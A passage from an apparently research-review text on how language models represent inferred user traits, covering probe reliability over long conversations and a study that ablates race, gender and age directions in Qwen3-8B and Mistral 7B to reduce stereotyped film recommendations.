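A model could therefore register a change quickly and still give advice that reflects the old situation. If models handle health information the way they handle booking details, which nobody seems to have tested, a user who first says they are well and later hints at a disorder might keep getting advice for a healthy person, and someone who corrects a mistaken impression might keep getting unnecessary warnings.

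Long conversations may also make the user's condition harder to monitor. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the representation of information relevant to the conversation can shift greatly along directions for concepts such as factuality, while the representation of generic information mostly stays the same. A probe for illness trained on short chats could give wrong results on a long one, even if the model still represented the user's condition correctly.

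### Removing the influence of inferred traits

If a model's picture of its user leads to unfair treatment, developers could try to remove the part responsible. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on film recommendations. They wrote matched conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of playground games, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction v for each trait. They then ablated this direction during the reply, with an adjustable strength α:

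h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary ablation. In Qwen3-8B, using the direction for race lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by 9.2 or 12.8 percentage points, depending on which other trait the conversation hinted at. A random direction had almost no effect. On a separate measure of how far the recommendations had shifted, the intervention worked up to 9.2 times as well as a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics.

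These results come from the strongest setting, α = 5, which removes the trait's influence and then pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the original component along v is 2, setting α to 1 reduces it to 0, while setting α to 5 takes it to −8. The results therefore overstate what removal alone would achieve.

The intervention was also hard to confine to one trait. In Mistral 7B, using the gender direction lowered gender-associated recommendations by 16.9 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, however, an attempt to target one trait lowered race-associated recommendations by 13.0 points and age-associated ones by 10.4 points.

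Using this approach to fix unfair refusals assumes that the model's picture of its user affects refusal. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer an identity, and the approach could reduce stereotyped recommendations even if the models have no such picture. A mention of playground games, for example, might lead to children's films simply because the topics are related. Yan and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so it is unclear whether the approach would make them fairer.

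Yan and colleagues also warn that removing the influence of age could take away suitable recommendations for children along with the stereotypes. The same method applied to illness could make a model treat the user who hints at an eating disorder like anyone else. Developers would need to remove the influence of race but keep the influence of youth or illness, and the results from Qwen3-8B suggest this won't be possible in every model.
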